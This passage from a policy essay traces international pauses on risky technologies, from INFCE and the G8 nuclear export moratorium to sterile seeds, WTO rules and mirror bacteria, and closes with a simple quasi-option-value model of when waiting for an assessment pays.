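The Americans saw as losses the reports' "grossly exaggerated" growth forecasts, low estimates of future uranium supply, and strong economic case for breeders. They also thought that the reports understated the risks of plutonium, coming "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal", and relied too much on safeguards and vague institutional measures. Later events showed that the Americans were right about growth and largely right about uranium, since no lasting uranium shortage had developed by 2000.

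By the following March other Americans were using INFCE to argue against their own government's policy. The NRC had suspended a general study of plutonium fuel, and the licensing that depended on it, until INFCE ended. *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a paper officials wrote for Carter's cabinet-level Policy Review Committee, reports that a group of scientists, including seven Nobel laureates, asked the president in light of INFCE to have the NRC finish the study. A bill to force the NRC to reopen the study failed in committee by one vote.

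Hanrahan wrote his memo to help the commissioners answer such claims. He complained that many people had mischaracterised the results as American agreement with everything favourable to reprocessing. His draft reply relied on the findings that spent fuel could be stored safely, that it could be disposed of without reprocessing, and that recycling in light-water reactors would save little. He added the conclusion of a separate Energy Department study that a fuel cycle without reprocessing was vulnerable only to the most sophisticated threats. The draft left out the possible savings from breeder reactors, though his attached summary included them.

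The European Commission was just as selective. It told the Community's governments that INFCE had "by and large" confirmed their policy of keeping both kinds of plutonium recycling open. It stressed that no fuel cycle was free of risk and that none was in itself incompatible with stopping the spread of weapons. It also concluded that the American search for radically new methods was unlikely to produce the results Washington had hoped for. But the Community's ministers had apparently not waited for INFCE's results, since they approved three policy papers, on reprocessing, waste and fast reactors, on 18 February 1980, a week before its final conference.

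The Commission was right that INFCE had not condemned reprocessing. But it went too far in claiming confirmation, because the experts had found little economic value in one of the two uses of plutonium that the Community wanted to protect. Still, Vance and Smith privately admitted that where participants had disagreed, usually only a small minority had shared the American view. Their admission is more believable because they had good reason to present the study to Carter as a success.

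### Plutonium storage and supply guarantees

The IAEA's founding statute already provided for countries to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency, to keep them from building up national stockpiles, but nobody had put this into practice. From 1978, an expert group from 24 countries worked on a system in which owners would place separated plutonium in an international store and withdraw it for a stated peaceful use, which inspectors could then verify. Ordinary safeguards didn't tie plutonium to a particular use.

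Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, partners in the enrichment company Urenco, needed the store before they could ship fuel to Brazil. The Carter administration had at first discouraged the idea because it feared that a store would make reprocessing look legitimate. By February 1980 Smith expected other countries to create one "with or without us" and wanted to help write the rules.

His prediction proved wrong. The expert group finished in 1982 without agreeing on a system, and the old provision in the statute remained unused. The main difficulty was deciding when an owner could have its plutonium back. A store that releases plutonium on request provides little protection, but a country that has to justify each withdrawal loses some of the security for which it separated the plutonium. West Germany wanted to be certain of its plutonium's return, while Argentina and India feared that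 the rules would be too strict. The United States wanted to keep its veto over plutonium from American fuel. At the IAEA's 1980 General Conference, France said it hoped for a system that would strengthen safeguards, according to the IAEA's record, but it didn't want to place all of its civil plutonium in the scheme.

The Committee on Assurances of Supply, which the IAEA's board created in 1980, took up the customers' complaint. INFCE's experts had found few interruptions of fuel supply, but they thought sudden changes in suppliers' rules were making it hard to plan. They recommended that a supplier with a veto over reprocessing settle how it would use that veto before signing a long-term contract.

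The committee was to advise the board, so its agreements alone would not have bound any government. According to a United Nations paper, the committee's members agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. At their third session they adopted an open-ended list of eight headings, with topics that individual members had proposed, and chose from it as they went along. Suppliers and customers never agreed on common principles, and the committee stopped meeting in 1987. A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also ended that year without agreed principles.

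The United States had been reluctant from the beginning to hold multilateral talks on trade rules. Vance and Smith warned that such talks might isolate the country and set poorer countries against richer ones, and they wanted to prevent the talks by making the United States a more reliable supplier. A committee that worked by consensus was unlikely to produce rules that a leading supplier did not want.

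### Research reactors and the 1997 guidelines

Work on research reactors went much better. Scientists use these small reactors for experiments and to make medical isotopes, and many ran on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. INFCE's participants agreed that most could switch to lower-enriched fuel, provided this didn't impose an economic burden or hold back research. The United States had started developing replacement fuels in 1978. Since then, governments and operators have converted or shut down more than 100 reactors and isotope plants that used highly enriched uranium.

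No treaty requires these conversions. Operators made them under national programmes and contracts with suppliers, with some pressure from American law. In 1992 Congress allowed exports of highly enriched uranium for research reactors only if no suitable lower-enriched fuel existed and the operator had promised to switch once it did. Conversion was also easier to accept than a limit on reprocessing, because operators could keep their reactors and their research, and the United States, which supplied much of the fuel, was offering a substitute.

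The plutonium management guidelines came much later and had a looser connection to INFCE. Nine countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland) began discussing them in 1994, and each sent the IAEA a diplomatic note in late 1997. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998) reproduces the notes, in which each government describes policies that it "has decided to adopt" for managing plutonium and says it will regularly publish information about them.

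The guidelines are therefore a political commitment. They have produced useful public figures, but a government can stop reporting without breaking a treaty. In its note, China promised to publish the information the guidelines called for. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, 2026) lists each country's holdings at the end of 2024, and the entry for China is "Unreported".

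### How the United States came to accept reprocessing

INFCE had let the United States put off decisions about what Japan and Western Europe could do with American fuel, and when it ended, Washington had to make them. Smith proposed that the United States approve reprocessing for several years at a time, instead of case by case, and let its allies use the plutonium in specified breeder and advanced reactor programmes. In return, the allies would hold off on commercial recycling in ordinary reactors, support an effective plutonium store, and require new customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

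He had a strong practical argument. The United States had no veto over reprocessing inside Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation. According to the PRC, the United States would control less than 30 per cent of European and Japanese used fuel by 2000 without new agreements, and less than half even with them. A hard line would mainly affect Japan, which had been more helpful on non-proliferation than the Europeans.

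Smith's opponents doubted that anyone would need so much plutonium. Gerald Oplinger, on the National Security Council staff, warned that the planned plants would produce a surplus of several hundred tons by 2000 and that their owners would then want to burn it in ordinary reactors. Robert Gallucci, at the State Department, thought it was a mistake to assume breeders were inevitable. Both men's memos appear in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Carter allowed Smith to open talks in the summer of 1980, but Carter's election defeat in November ended them.

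In 1981 President Ronald Reagan reversed much of Carter's policy. He lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing in the United States and said that his administration would not obstruct reprocessing or breeders in countries with advanced programmes that posed no proliferation risk. These presidential policies did not bind other governments, and a later president could withdraw them. American companies showed little interest in returning to reprocessing, and the owners of the unfinished Barnwell plant abandoned it in 1983.

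Japan got a more durable result in 1987, when it concluded a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress approved the agreement the following year. It gave Japan what the National Security Archive calls "comprehensive advanced consent" to reprocess, so Japan no longer had to ask permission for each shipment. Settling the matter with Europe took until 1996, when an agreement giving long-term consent took effect. Congress had told the executive branch in 1978 to obtain a veto over reprocessing in Euratom, and successive presidents had extended the deadline year after year.

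Both agreements, the main treaties to come out of the dispute, are legally binding. They gave long-term permission for the activity that Ford and Carter had wanted other countries to postpone.

### The plutonium that accumulated

The PRC had described three possible futures for Western Europe and Japan. If every reprocessing plant and breeder went ahead on schedule, these countries would have over 350 tonnes more plutonium in 2000 than their breeders and advanced reactors needed. If reprocessing plants kept breaking down as they had in the 1970s, there would be little or no surplus. In an intermediate case, the surplus would be about 160 tonnes, of which 60 would be Japanese.

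Britain, France and Japan held about 263 tonnes of separated civil plutonium at the end of 2024, based on the figures in the Office for Atomic Energy Policy's table. This total isn't directly comparable with the PRC's, which counted only surplus plutonium of the types that fission most readily and covered a shorter period. But it shows that Oplinger was right to worry. The reprocessing plants ran late, and few of the breeders that were supposed to use the plutonium were built.

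Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. It separated no plutonium that year and used none in a reactor. Its breeder reactor at Monju ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years before the government decided in 2016 to close it. The Tokai plant, which the two governments had argued hard over, is also closing. Its successor at Rokkasho was still under construction, according to the national regulator's accounts for 2025, NRA's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*.

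Japanese utilities now plan to use the plutonium held abroad as fuel in ordinary light-water reactors, the use that Japan had put off under the Tokai agreement. Because there are few breeder reactors to use the plutonium, this has become the main way to reduce the stock. In 2025 a French plant made 1.3 tonnes of it into fuel for two reactors at Takahama, and the fuel reached Japan by the end of the year.

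### How much cheap uranium explains

Uranium sold for more than $40 a pound in the late 1970s, about half that in the early 1980s, and around $10 for much of the 1990s. INFCE's experts had said that the case for reprocessing depended on this price, so cheap uranium may explain some of the decline in reprocessing and breeder plans, but probably not all of it.

The timing doesn't fit, though, because by May 1980, before most of the fall, the PRC was already reporting that programmes in France, Britain and Japan had slipped substantially, which it blamed on technical trouble and public opposition. The only commercial plant then operating, in France, had run at less than a quarter of its capacity since 1972. Tokai had been out of action for longer than it had run. Windscale's plant for high-burn-up fuel had closed after handling 100 tonnes, and political objections had blocked a large plant in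 West Germany. Breeders had also become much more expensive to build than officials had expected.

Cheap uranium also did not stop projects that were already funded. Japanese utilities had agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of new plants in France and Britain, plus large reprocessing fees. Britain and France finished those plants as the uranium price fell. A utility that has already paid for reprocessing and has nowhere else to put its used fuel will not cancel because fresh uranium has become cheaper.

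Price and reactor orders also affected each other. Utilities built far fewer reactors than they had planned, which helped make uranium cheap and removed the need for breeders. Early technical and political setbacks delayed governments' and companies' plans, and cheap uranium best explains why they didn't revive them in the 1980s and 1990s. Barnwell is good evidence of this, because investors saw little profit in reprocessing even after the American government withdrew its objection. They also had reason to fear that another president would change the rules again.

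### Did it fail?

The National Security Archive notes that INFCE didn't rank fuel cycles by risk, find a technical way to make reprocessing safe from misuse, or persuade everyone to accept the American view of recycling. Critics can add that its conclusions weren't binding and that the plutonium surplus Carter's officials feared later appeared.

But a binding INFCE might not have done better, and governments with reprocessing plants might not have joined it. If the participants had been negotiating a treaty in 1980, only a small minority would have supported the United States on most of the disputed points. The talks would most likely have produced either no treaty or one that protected the right to reprocess. The United States later conceded much the same right to Japan and Europe.

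Smith concluded that INFCE had eased tensions over nuclear policy, "at least for its duration", and had helped governments understand one another. The Tokai case supports this view, since the allies managed a serious quarrel through a series of temporary extensions. The calm also depended on American restraint. While INFCE was under way, Washington decided case by case whether American-supplied fuel could be sent abroad for reprocessing, and it refused no requests. The European Commission was less satisfied because it thought INFCE had failed to remove the fear that governments would disrupt nuclear trade by changing their rules unilaterally.

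INFCE's best claim to success is that its experts said plainly, in front of the owners of reprocessing plants, that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little. They were right, but the governments most committed to plutonium already had other reasons for wanting it, so the finding gave them no reason to stop. In 1980 Japan's Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded that the country did not need a second reprocessing plant. White House staff called the report "something of a bombshell", but Japan went ahead with the plant.

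## What is deferred, by whom and until when

The participants in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) did not jointly defer anything. Governments that want a deferral have to choose which act to defer, who will defer it, for how long, and what will end the deferral.

The deferred act can be any step from the first experiment to the last sale. Scientists can stop research, companies can stop building, regulators can withhold licences, and exporting governments can refuse transfers. Stopping research prevents the most harm if the technology turns out to be dangerous, but it also stops people from learning whether it is. If only sales are halted, that learning can continue, but so can investment, which makes a later refusal harder. The choice of act also limits who can usefully promise to defer it, because a promise achieves little if the people making it don't control the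 act or if their rivals can easily perform it instead.

Some deferrals last until another process ends, as Japan's did under the Tokai agreement. The exit rule matters most when participants still disagree at the end. Opponents can wait out a pause that lapses on a set date unless everyone renews it, while supporters can prolong one that continues until everyone accepts an assessment by rejecting every assessment. In 2004 the Group of Eight (G8), a forum of large industrial countries, adopted a pause on nuclear exports that would lapse after a year. In 2000 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting living things, had adopted an open-ended pause on sterile seeds.

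### The G8 pause on nuclear transfers

In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Scheinman (2004) argues in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that Khan's dealings with Libya and Iran showed that buyers no longer depended on governments for sensitive equipment. That February President George W. Bush asked supplier countries, without proposing an end date, to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that didn't already have a full-scale working plant.

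The G8 leaders, meeting in June at Sea Island in the US state of Georgia, declared in their *G-8 Action Plan on Nonproliferation* that for one year "it would be prudent not to inaugurate new initiatives" to transfer enrichment and reprocessing equipment and technology to additional states. They called on all other countries to do the same.

Their wording exempted a good deal of trade. The pause applied only to "new initiatives", which excluded contracts already under way, and to "additional states", which excluded sales among countries that already had the technology. European manufacturers could therefore go on supplying centrifuges for new enrichment plants in France and the United States. The pause also didn't cover countries that developed enrichment themselves or bought the equipment on the black market, as Khan's customers had.

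The leaders wanted to use the year to rewrite the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the successor to the London suppliers' meetings of the 1970s. The group had 44 member governments at the time, and the Arms Control Association describes it as a voluntary regime whose members promise to coordinate and restrict their nuclear trade. Its rule on the most sensitive plants was vague. In the version the IAEA (2003) circulated, suppliers "should exercise restraint" and should encourage buyers to accept alternatives to purely national plants. The G8 wanted precise criteria in place by its next summit, and the pause would prevent sales under the old wording in the meantime.

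The suppliers missed that deadline and several later ones. The G8's *Gleneagles Statement on Non-Proliferation* of July 2005 reported progress on the criteria and renewed the pause for another year. At St Petersburg in 2006, the leaders called on the suppliers to agree by 2007. By then some G8 members had tired of the arrangement. A leaked American cable, published as Scoop's *Third G-8 Nonproliferation Directors' Group (Npdg)*, reports that the United States wanted language keeping the moratorium, but officials preparing the 2007 summit could not agree on it.

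The G8 leaders compromised in the *Heiligendamm Statement on Non-Proliferation* by agreeing only to continue "previously agreed actions", without naming the pause. They regretted that the suppliers had reached no consensus and said that if there was still none by 2008, they would "seriously consider alternative strategies", which they left unspecified.

In 2008 the G8 replaced the pause with a condition. Members agreed that for the next year they would transfer enrichment technology to additional states only as equipment that the buyer could run but not reproduce, known in the trade as a black box (G8, 2008). The same terms would apply to reprocessing "where technically feasible". Reprocessing uses more conventional and more widely known industrial methods, as Scheinman points out, so a black box would hide less.

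The suppliers had produced a draft by November 2008, which diplomats called the "clean text", but still couldn't adopt it. The G8's *L'Aquila Statement on Non-Proliferation* of July 2009 committed the leaders to apply the draft as national policy for a year without waiting for the other suppliers. The leaders repeated the commitment in June 2010. The Indian newspaper *The Hindu* described this as the renewal of a ban on sales to countries, such as India, that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

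The G8 refrained from new transfers for four years and then applied interim conditions for three. The annual expiry date was useful because it forced the leaders to look at the subject every summer. It also let any one of them refuse renewal, and the American cable suggests that this risk was real by 2007. The leaders never said what would apply if they failed to agree. Without a new text, each government would have fallen back on the suppliers' old promise of restraint.

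### The criteria of 2011

The suppliers finally agreed in June 2011, by which time they had 46 members. Under the new guidelines, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), a supplier should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets six criteria. In short, the buyer must:

- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it;
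- not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA report before the agency's board;
- follow the suppliers' guidelines and have reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
- have an agreement with the supplier ruling out explosive use and accepting permanent safeguards;
- protect the plant against theft and attack to agreed standards;
- follow international safety standards.

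The buyer should also have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Until it does, suppliers may accept a regional system of accounting for nuclear material instead. This exception suited Argentina and Brazil, which run such a system together and have not accepted the protocol. Both are members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they could have blocked the whole text.

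For enrichment plants, suppliers should ask the buyer for a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. They should avoid handing over the designs behind any technology that was already working on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Partners developing newer methods can share them until they are ready to deploy a prototype, and the black-box rule applies from then on. The suppliers were to review the enrichment arrangements every five years from 2013, because the technology would change.

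This was much more precise than the 2003 wording, and the IAEA reproduces the same central rule in a later revision. The rule remained a political commitment, in which the governments wrote that they had "decided to act in accordance with" the guidelines under their own laws. A buyer who failed the test could still find a willing seller outside the group.

How much the pause contributed is hard to say, but it probably prevented few sales, because few countries were trying to buy such plants between 2004 and 2011. It may have helped mainly in the negotiation. After 2008 the G8 countries, which included most of the important sellers, were already applying nearly the same rule they wanted the others to accept. A government holding out for looser terms in the full group could no longer expect to get them from those sellers.

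### The moratorium that nobody adopted

The G8 pause included no joint study because the suppliers were bargaining over export rules. The IAEA produced a study separately. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting all plants that make nuclear fuel under multinational control. In 2004 he appointed an international expert group under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, and the group reported in February 2005.

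The experts' report offered five options, from the least to the most ambitious. Suppliers could give customers better long-term contracts. The IAEA could guarantee fuel supplies, perhaps with a fuel bank. Owners could voluntarily turn existing plants into multinational ones. Countries could build new plants jointly, perhaps within a region. If nuclear power expanded greatly, governments could organise the fuel cycle around stronger multilateral arrangements. The experts did not ask any country to give up its legal right to make fuel.

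Alongside the study, ElBaradei proposed a five-year hold on new enrichment and reprocessing plants to give governments time to agree on a system. He argued that the industry already had more than enough capacity. In December 2004, a high-level panel advising the UN secretary-general had already recommended a voluntary, time-limited moratorium on building such plants, with guaranteed fuel for countries that joined. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in May 2005 to review the treaty but could not reach consensus on anything of substance, including a moratorium.

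Unlike the G8 pause, which covered only some exports, ElBaradei's proposal called on every country to stop building enrichment and reprocessing plants, including countries that already had them. Japan was preparing to start up its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, companies were planning enrichment plants in the United States and France, and Brazil was about to open one of its own. Iran was under pressure to stop enriching and insisted on its right to continue. All of them would have had to interrupt projects at home. The G8 governments had few plans to make the exports they gave up, so their promise was easier to make, and other countries could reasonably see it as a pause only for those without the technology.

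The G8 leaders welcomed the expert report at Gleneagles, as the IAEA noted, and promised to work for "genuine access" to nuclear fuel for countries that did without their own plants. The modest options fared best, including a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that the IAEA's board approved in 2010 and that received its uranium in 2019. No multinational plant of the kind ElBaradei had in mind followed. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, attributes this mainly to a lack of commercial advantage, since most countries could already buy fuel easily on the market.

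In the 1970s Secretary of State Henry Kissinger publicly supported a multinational reprocessing plant in Iran, but Cleary reports that in private he called the idea a "fraud". He worried that the host government might one day expel its foreign partners, who might not protest for fear of harming their other interests.

In his essay, first published in 1981, Scheinman accepted that a moratorium on transfers could gain time while governments devised something better. But he thought denying technology could not work as a long-term strategy, because countries would not hold back forever from seeking it. The 2011 criteria partly meet his objection because they specify what a country must do to qualify.

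### Sterile seeds

Biologists can engineer a crop so that its harvested seeds won't grow, which obliges farmers to buy new seed each year. An American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented one such method in 1998, and campaigners soon named it "Terminator". The official term, genetic use restriction technology, also covers methods that leave the seed fertile but let the seller switch a particular trait on or off. Sterile seeds could also benefit the environment by stopping engineered genes from spreading to other plants.

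Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted *Agricultural biological diversity* (decision V/5) in Nairobi in May 2000. They noted that there were no reliable data on genetic use restriction technologies and recommended that member governments approve no field tests until "appropriate scientific data" could justify them. They also recommended that governments not approve commercial use until scientists had carried out transparent and strictly controlled assessments of the effects on ecology, society, food security and health, and had validated the conditions for safe and beneficial use.

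Regulators were to carry out this deferral by withholding permission for field trials. Laboratory research could continue, so companies could keep improving the technology and scientists could keep learning about it. But the members asked for data before the first field trial, and field trials are how researchers usually find out what a crop does outdoors. Laboratory and greenhouse studies could supply some of that data, but very little on how the technology would affect the income of small farmers who had always saved seed.

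The rule for ending the deferral set a condition but no date. The members also did not say who would judge whether the data were appropriate or the assessments good enough. On a literal reading, each government could decide for itself, since the decision was only a recommendation. The campaigners who had fought for a ban saw the decision as a defeat. The ETC Group (2000), then called RAFI, accused a minority of delegates from rich countries of ignoring most of the world's nations.

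An expert group met in Montreal in February 2003 to consider the effects on smallholders and indigenous communities, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported on the effects on crops and farming systems. At their seventh meeting, in 2004, the members took note of the FAO's work and sent the expert report to their scientific advisers, asking for advice in time for the next meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision *Agricultural biological diversity*.

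A draft at that meeting, held in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006, would have allowed governments to assess the risks of sterile seeds case by case. Malaysia, speaking for the developing countries, wanted to delete this provision, with support from Argentina and Norway, while New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland wanted to keep it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). Case-by-case assessment would have turned a pause on a whole class of products into an ordinary licensing system, in which a company could seek approval for one seed without anyone having to decide about the rest.

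The developing countries won when the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed the 2000 text in *Agricultural biodiversity*, decision VIII/23, and encouraged more research within its terms. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2006) reported that many countries, campaigners and indigenous groups celebrated the rejection of case-by-case assessment, and it described the 2000 decision as a ban on field testing. The campaigners were now defending the 2000 text as a ban, although they had earlier attacked it for not being one.

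The pause on sterile seeds under the Convention on Biological Diversity still stands. The Convention's secretariat marks the paragraph that sets it out as active, but marks the members' invitation to the FAO to study the technology as implemented and retired. The Convention's page *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* lists the studies from 2003 and 2004 beneath the unchanged text of 2000. The experts finished the work the members requested, but the members had never agreed on how much evidence would be enough.

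No company has sold sterile seeds of this kind, though the Convention is probably only part of the reason. After a public outcry, Monsanto, the largest firm in the business, had promised in 1999 not to commercialise them. Brazil and India later restricted the technology in national laws, which, unlike the recommendation, bind companies. The United States, where the patent originated, has never joined the Convention. No company has pressed hard for approval, so the pause has not been tested.

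### What trade law allows

A government that keeps waiting for better evidence may break its obligations under the World Trade Organization (WTO), as the European Union (EU) did with genetically modified crops. The EU approved no new crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though no EU institution formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Commission proposed rules for labelling and tracing the products. Applications then stalled at various stages.

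The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of genetically modified crops, complained to the WTO in 2003 about an EU moratorium on approving them. The EU replied that there was no moratorium. In September 2006, the WTO panel found that there had been one, at least from June 1999 to August 2003. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or question the EU's right to require approval before sale.

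The panel applied the WTO's agreement on measures to protect human, animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel took this to mean delay without a good reason, whatever its length. Regulators could therefore lawfully take a long time if they needed it to check an application.

The EU offered two main reasons, and the panel accepted neither as grounds for a general halt. The EU first argued that new labelling rules were on the way, but the panel answered that governments could have decided the applications under existing law. The EU also said that the science was complex and still changing. The panel agreed that regulators could be cautious and ask for more information, but held that they eventually had to decide. They could refuse an application, or approve it for a limited time or with conditions. The panel found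 undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

The panel did leave room for one kind of general pause. It thought that a government might be justified in suspending all final approvals while assessing new scientific evidence that contradicted what was known and was relevant to every product awaiting approval. This is very close to a pause-and-assess process. The EU's halt differed because the governments were waiting for legislation rather than responding to a new finding.

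Six EU countries had also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. They relied on a provision for temporary measures, which a government can use only if it meets four conditions:

- the scientific evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment;
- the government bases the measure on the relevant information it does have;
- it tries to obtain the missing information;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

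The bans failed the first condition. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops, so the panel concluded that there had been enough evidence to assess them. On this reading, a government can't call its evidence insufficient merely because it would like more certainty. In a later dispute over hormones in beef, decided in 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body was somewhat more lenient, accepting that new findings could make evidence insufficient again even if they didn't overturn everything scientists had believed.

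These rules make it harder to defend the kind of exit rule that the Convention's members chose for sterile seeds. If a seed company's government complained, an importing country could not rely on the recommendation of 2000 alone. The panel declined to interpret WTO rules in light of the Convention because the United States was not a party to it. The importing country would have to show that it was still gathering evidence and reviewing its position, and studies that ended two decades ago would be of little help. It would also struggle to justify a refusal on the grounds that farmers would lose income, since the health agreement deals mainly with disease, pests and contamination.

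Trade law was less of a threat to the G8 pause because G8 members were holding back their own exports, and because WTO rules contain an exception for security measures related to nuclear material.

### Mirror bacteria

Seed companies already had a patent on sterile seeds when governments began discussing them, and nuclear suppliers had already been selling their technology for decades. Scientists, however, have called for restraint on mirror bacteria before anyone can make them.

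Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth generally uses only one. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread in the environment with few natural enemies. Some of them had earlier hoped to create mirror cells. The group thought this was at least ten years away.

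"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extremely dangerous. Until then, it said, research with that goal should not go ahead and funders should not pay for it. The paper did not oppose work on mirror-image molecules for medicine. Like the Berg letter on recombinant DNA, it was an appeal by researchers to other researchers, but it concerned an organism that could not be made without several further advances.

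Others then made similar recommendations, though none had the power to enforce them. At a meeting in February 2025 to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference, a group of participants urged scientists not to create mirror life. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan for the danger, and urged governments to prevent the creation of mirror life through multilateral agreements and national regulation.

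Pausing this early sacrifices little, and the WTO's rule on undue delay does not yet apply because no product is awaiting approval. As with recombinant DNA, the researchers who would have to hold back are few enough to know one another. The main disagreement is over how early in the research the pause should begin. Some of the laboratory steps towards a mirror cell would also help chemists make mirror-image drugs, and researchers who want those drugs have resisted limits on the earlier steps. If the pause covers only the creation of the finished organism, people could do most of the work beforehand, leaving very little time to stop the last step.

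As with sterile seeds, the pause lasts until the evidence is good enough, and no one is responsible for deciding when it is. The scientists could accept this more easily because they thought an unnecessary wait would do little harm, while a mistaken release might be impossible to reverse. But they were also asking for proof that an organism is safe when nobody should make it to test it. Any such proof would have to come from indirect work, such as studies of how immune systems respond to mirror-image molecules.

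## When waiting for an assessment is worth its cost

Few pauses sacrifice as little as the one on mirror bacteria, so people need a way to weigh what they would lose by waiting against what they might learn. Two economics papers offered one in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* dealt with the development of natural areas, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases nobody can undo the step, and people will know more about its value later. Planners who ignore this future knowledge take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

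### The value of keeping a choice open

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period, when everyone knows what each use is worth. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, with (1) for developed land and (0) for preserved land. E is the average over all possible futures.

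Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)].

Waiting is worth B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}], because the planner will choose the better use once its value is known.

A planner who overlooks the information still to come picks whichever use is better on average, and so values waiting at only B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. This can't be higher than the correct value and is usually lower. Economists call the difference quasi-option value.

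Suppose developed land is certain to be worth 10 in the second period, while preserved land is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Preserved land is worth 8 on average, so a planner who compares averages develops now. A planner who waits to learn which value is right gets either 10 or 16, which averages 13. Keeping the choice open is worth 3, so the planner should develop now only if doing so brings in at least 3 more during the first period. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages anyway.

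The OECD lists three conditions for waiting to have quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A planner gains nothing by waiting if they can no longer act on what they learn. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says investors should go ahead only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the new information.

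This puts a price on Collingridge's advice to keep options open, though only for someone willing to estimate the probabilities, as Croy had objected.

### A simple model

The same reasoning applies to a technology awaiting release. Let release bring a benefit V if the technology is safe and a loss L if it is unsafe, and let p be the chance that it is unsafe. Waiting for a study reduces the benefit by a fraction d. If the technology is unsafe, the study detects the danger with probability q, in which case nobody releases it. The study never raises a false alarm.

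The table uses V = 100, L = 400, p = 0.1, d = 0.05 and q = 0.5. These numbers are purely illustrative.

| Case | Probability | Release now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 100 | 95 |
| Unsafe, and the study detects it | 0.05 | −400 | 0 |
| Unsafe, and the study misses it | 0.05 | −400 | −400 |
| Average | | 50 | 65.5 |

Immediate release looks worthwhile, since it yields 50 on average, but waiting yields 15.5 more. In general, where immediate release looks worthwhile, the gain from waiting is

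pqL − d(1 − p)V.

The first term, here 20, is the harm that the study prevents. The second, here 4.5, is the benefit lost to delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) similarly distinguishes the value of learning while one preserves something from the net value of preserving it. People who argue for a pause by pointing only to what a study might find leave out the benefit lost to delay.

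With these numbers, even a poor study is worthwhile, because it needs to catch only about one danger in nine to make up for the benefits lost to the delay. A longer study may not be worthwhile. If a second period of waiting reduced the benefit by another 5 per cent and raised the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6, it would prevent 4 more in harm but lose 4.5 in benefits. In that case the participants should stop after the first period, even though they would still miss half the dangers.

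False alarms quickly reduce the gain from waiting. If the experts judged a safe technology dangerous 18 per cent of the time, nearly all of that gain would disappear.

A study can also let a government approve a technology it would otherwise refuse. If p were 0.3, immediate release would lose 50 on average, so a sensible government would refuse. Waiting for the study and releasing only after a clean report would gain 6.5 on average.

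### A rival who does not wait

Now suppose that a rival outside the pause releases the technology anyway, with probability r. The study then prevents no harm, because the danger is already loose, and the rival takes a share s of the benefit from whoever waited. The gain from waiting becomes

(1 − r)pqL − d(1 − p)V − rs(1 − p)V.

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the expected safety gain falls from 20 to 8. Delay still costs 4.5 and business lost to the rival costs another 16.2, so waiting produces a net loss of 12.7. Waiting breaks even near r = 0.33, so on these numbers a party that puts the chance of a rival's release above about one in three does better by not waiting.

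Most of the loss from waiting is business that goes to the rival. If the rival took none, waiting would be worthwhile until r reached about 0.78. The rival gains the 16.2 that the waiting party loses, so the two together are still 3.5 better off than with immediate release. This makes possible a bargain in which others compensate the party that waits, much as President Ford offered fuel guarantees to countries that accepted limits on reprocessing.

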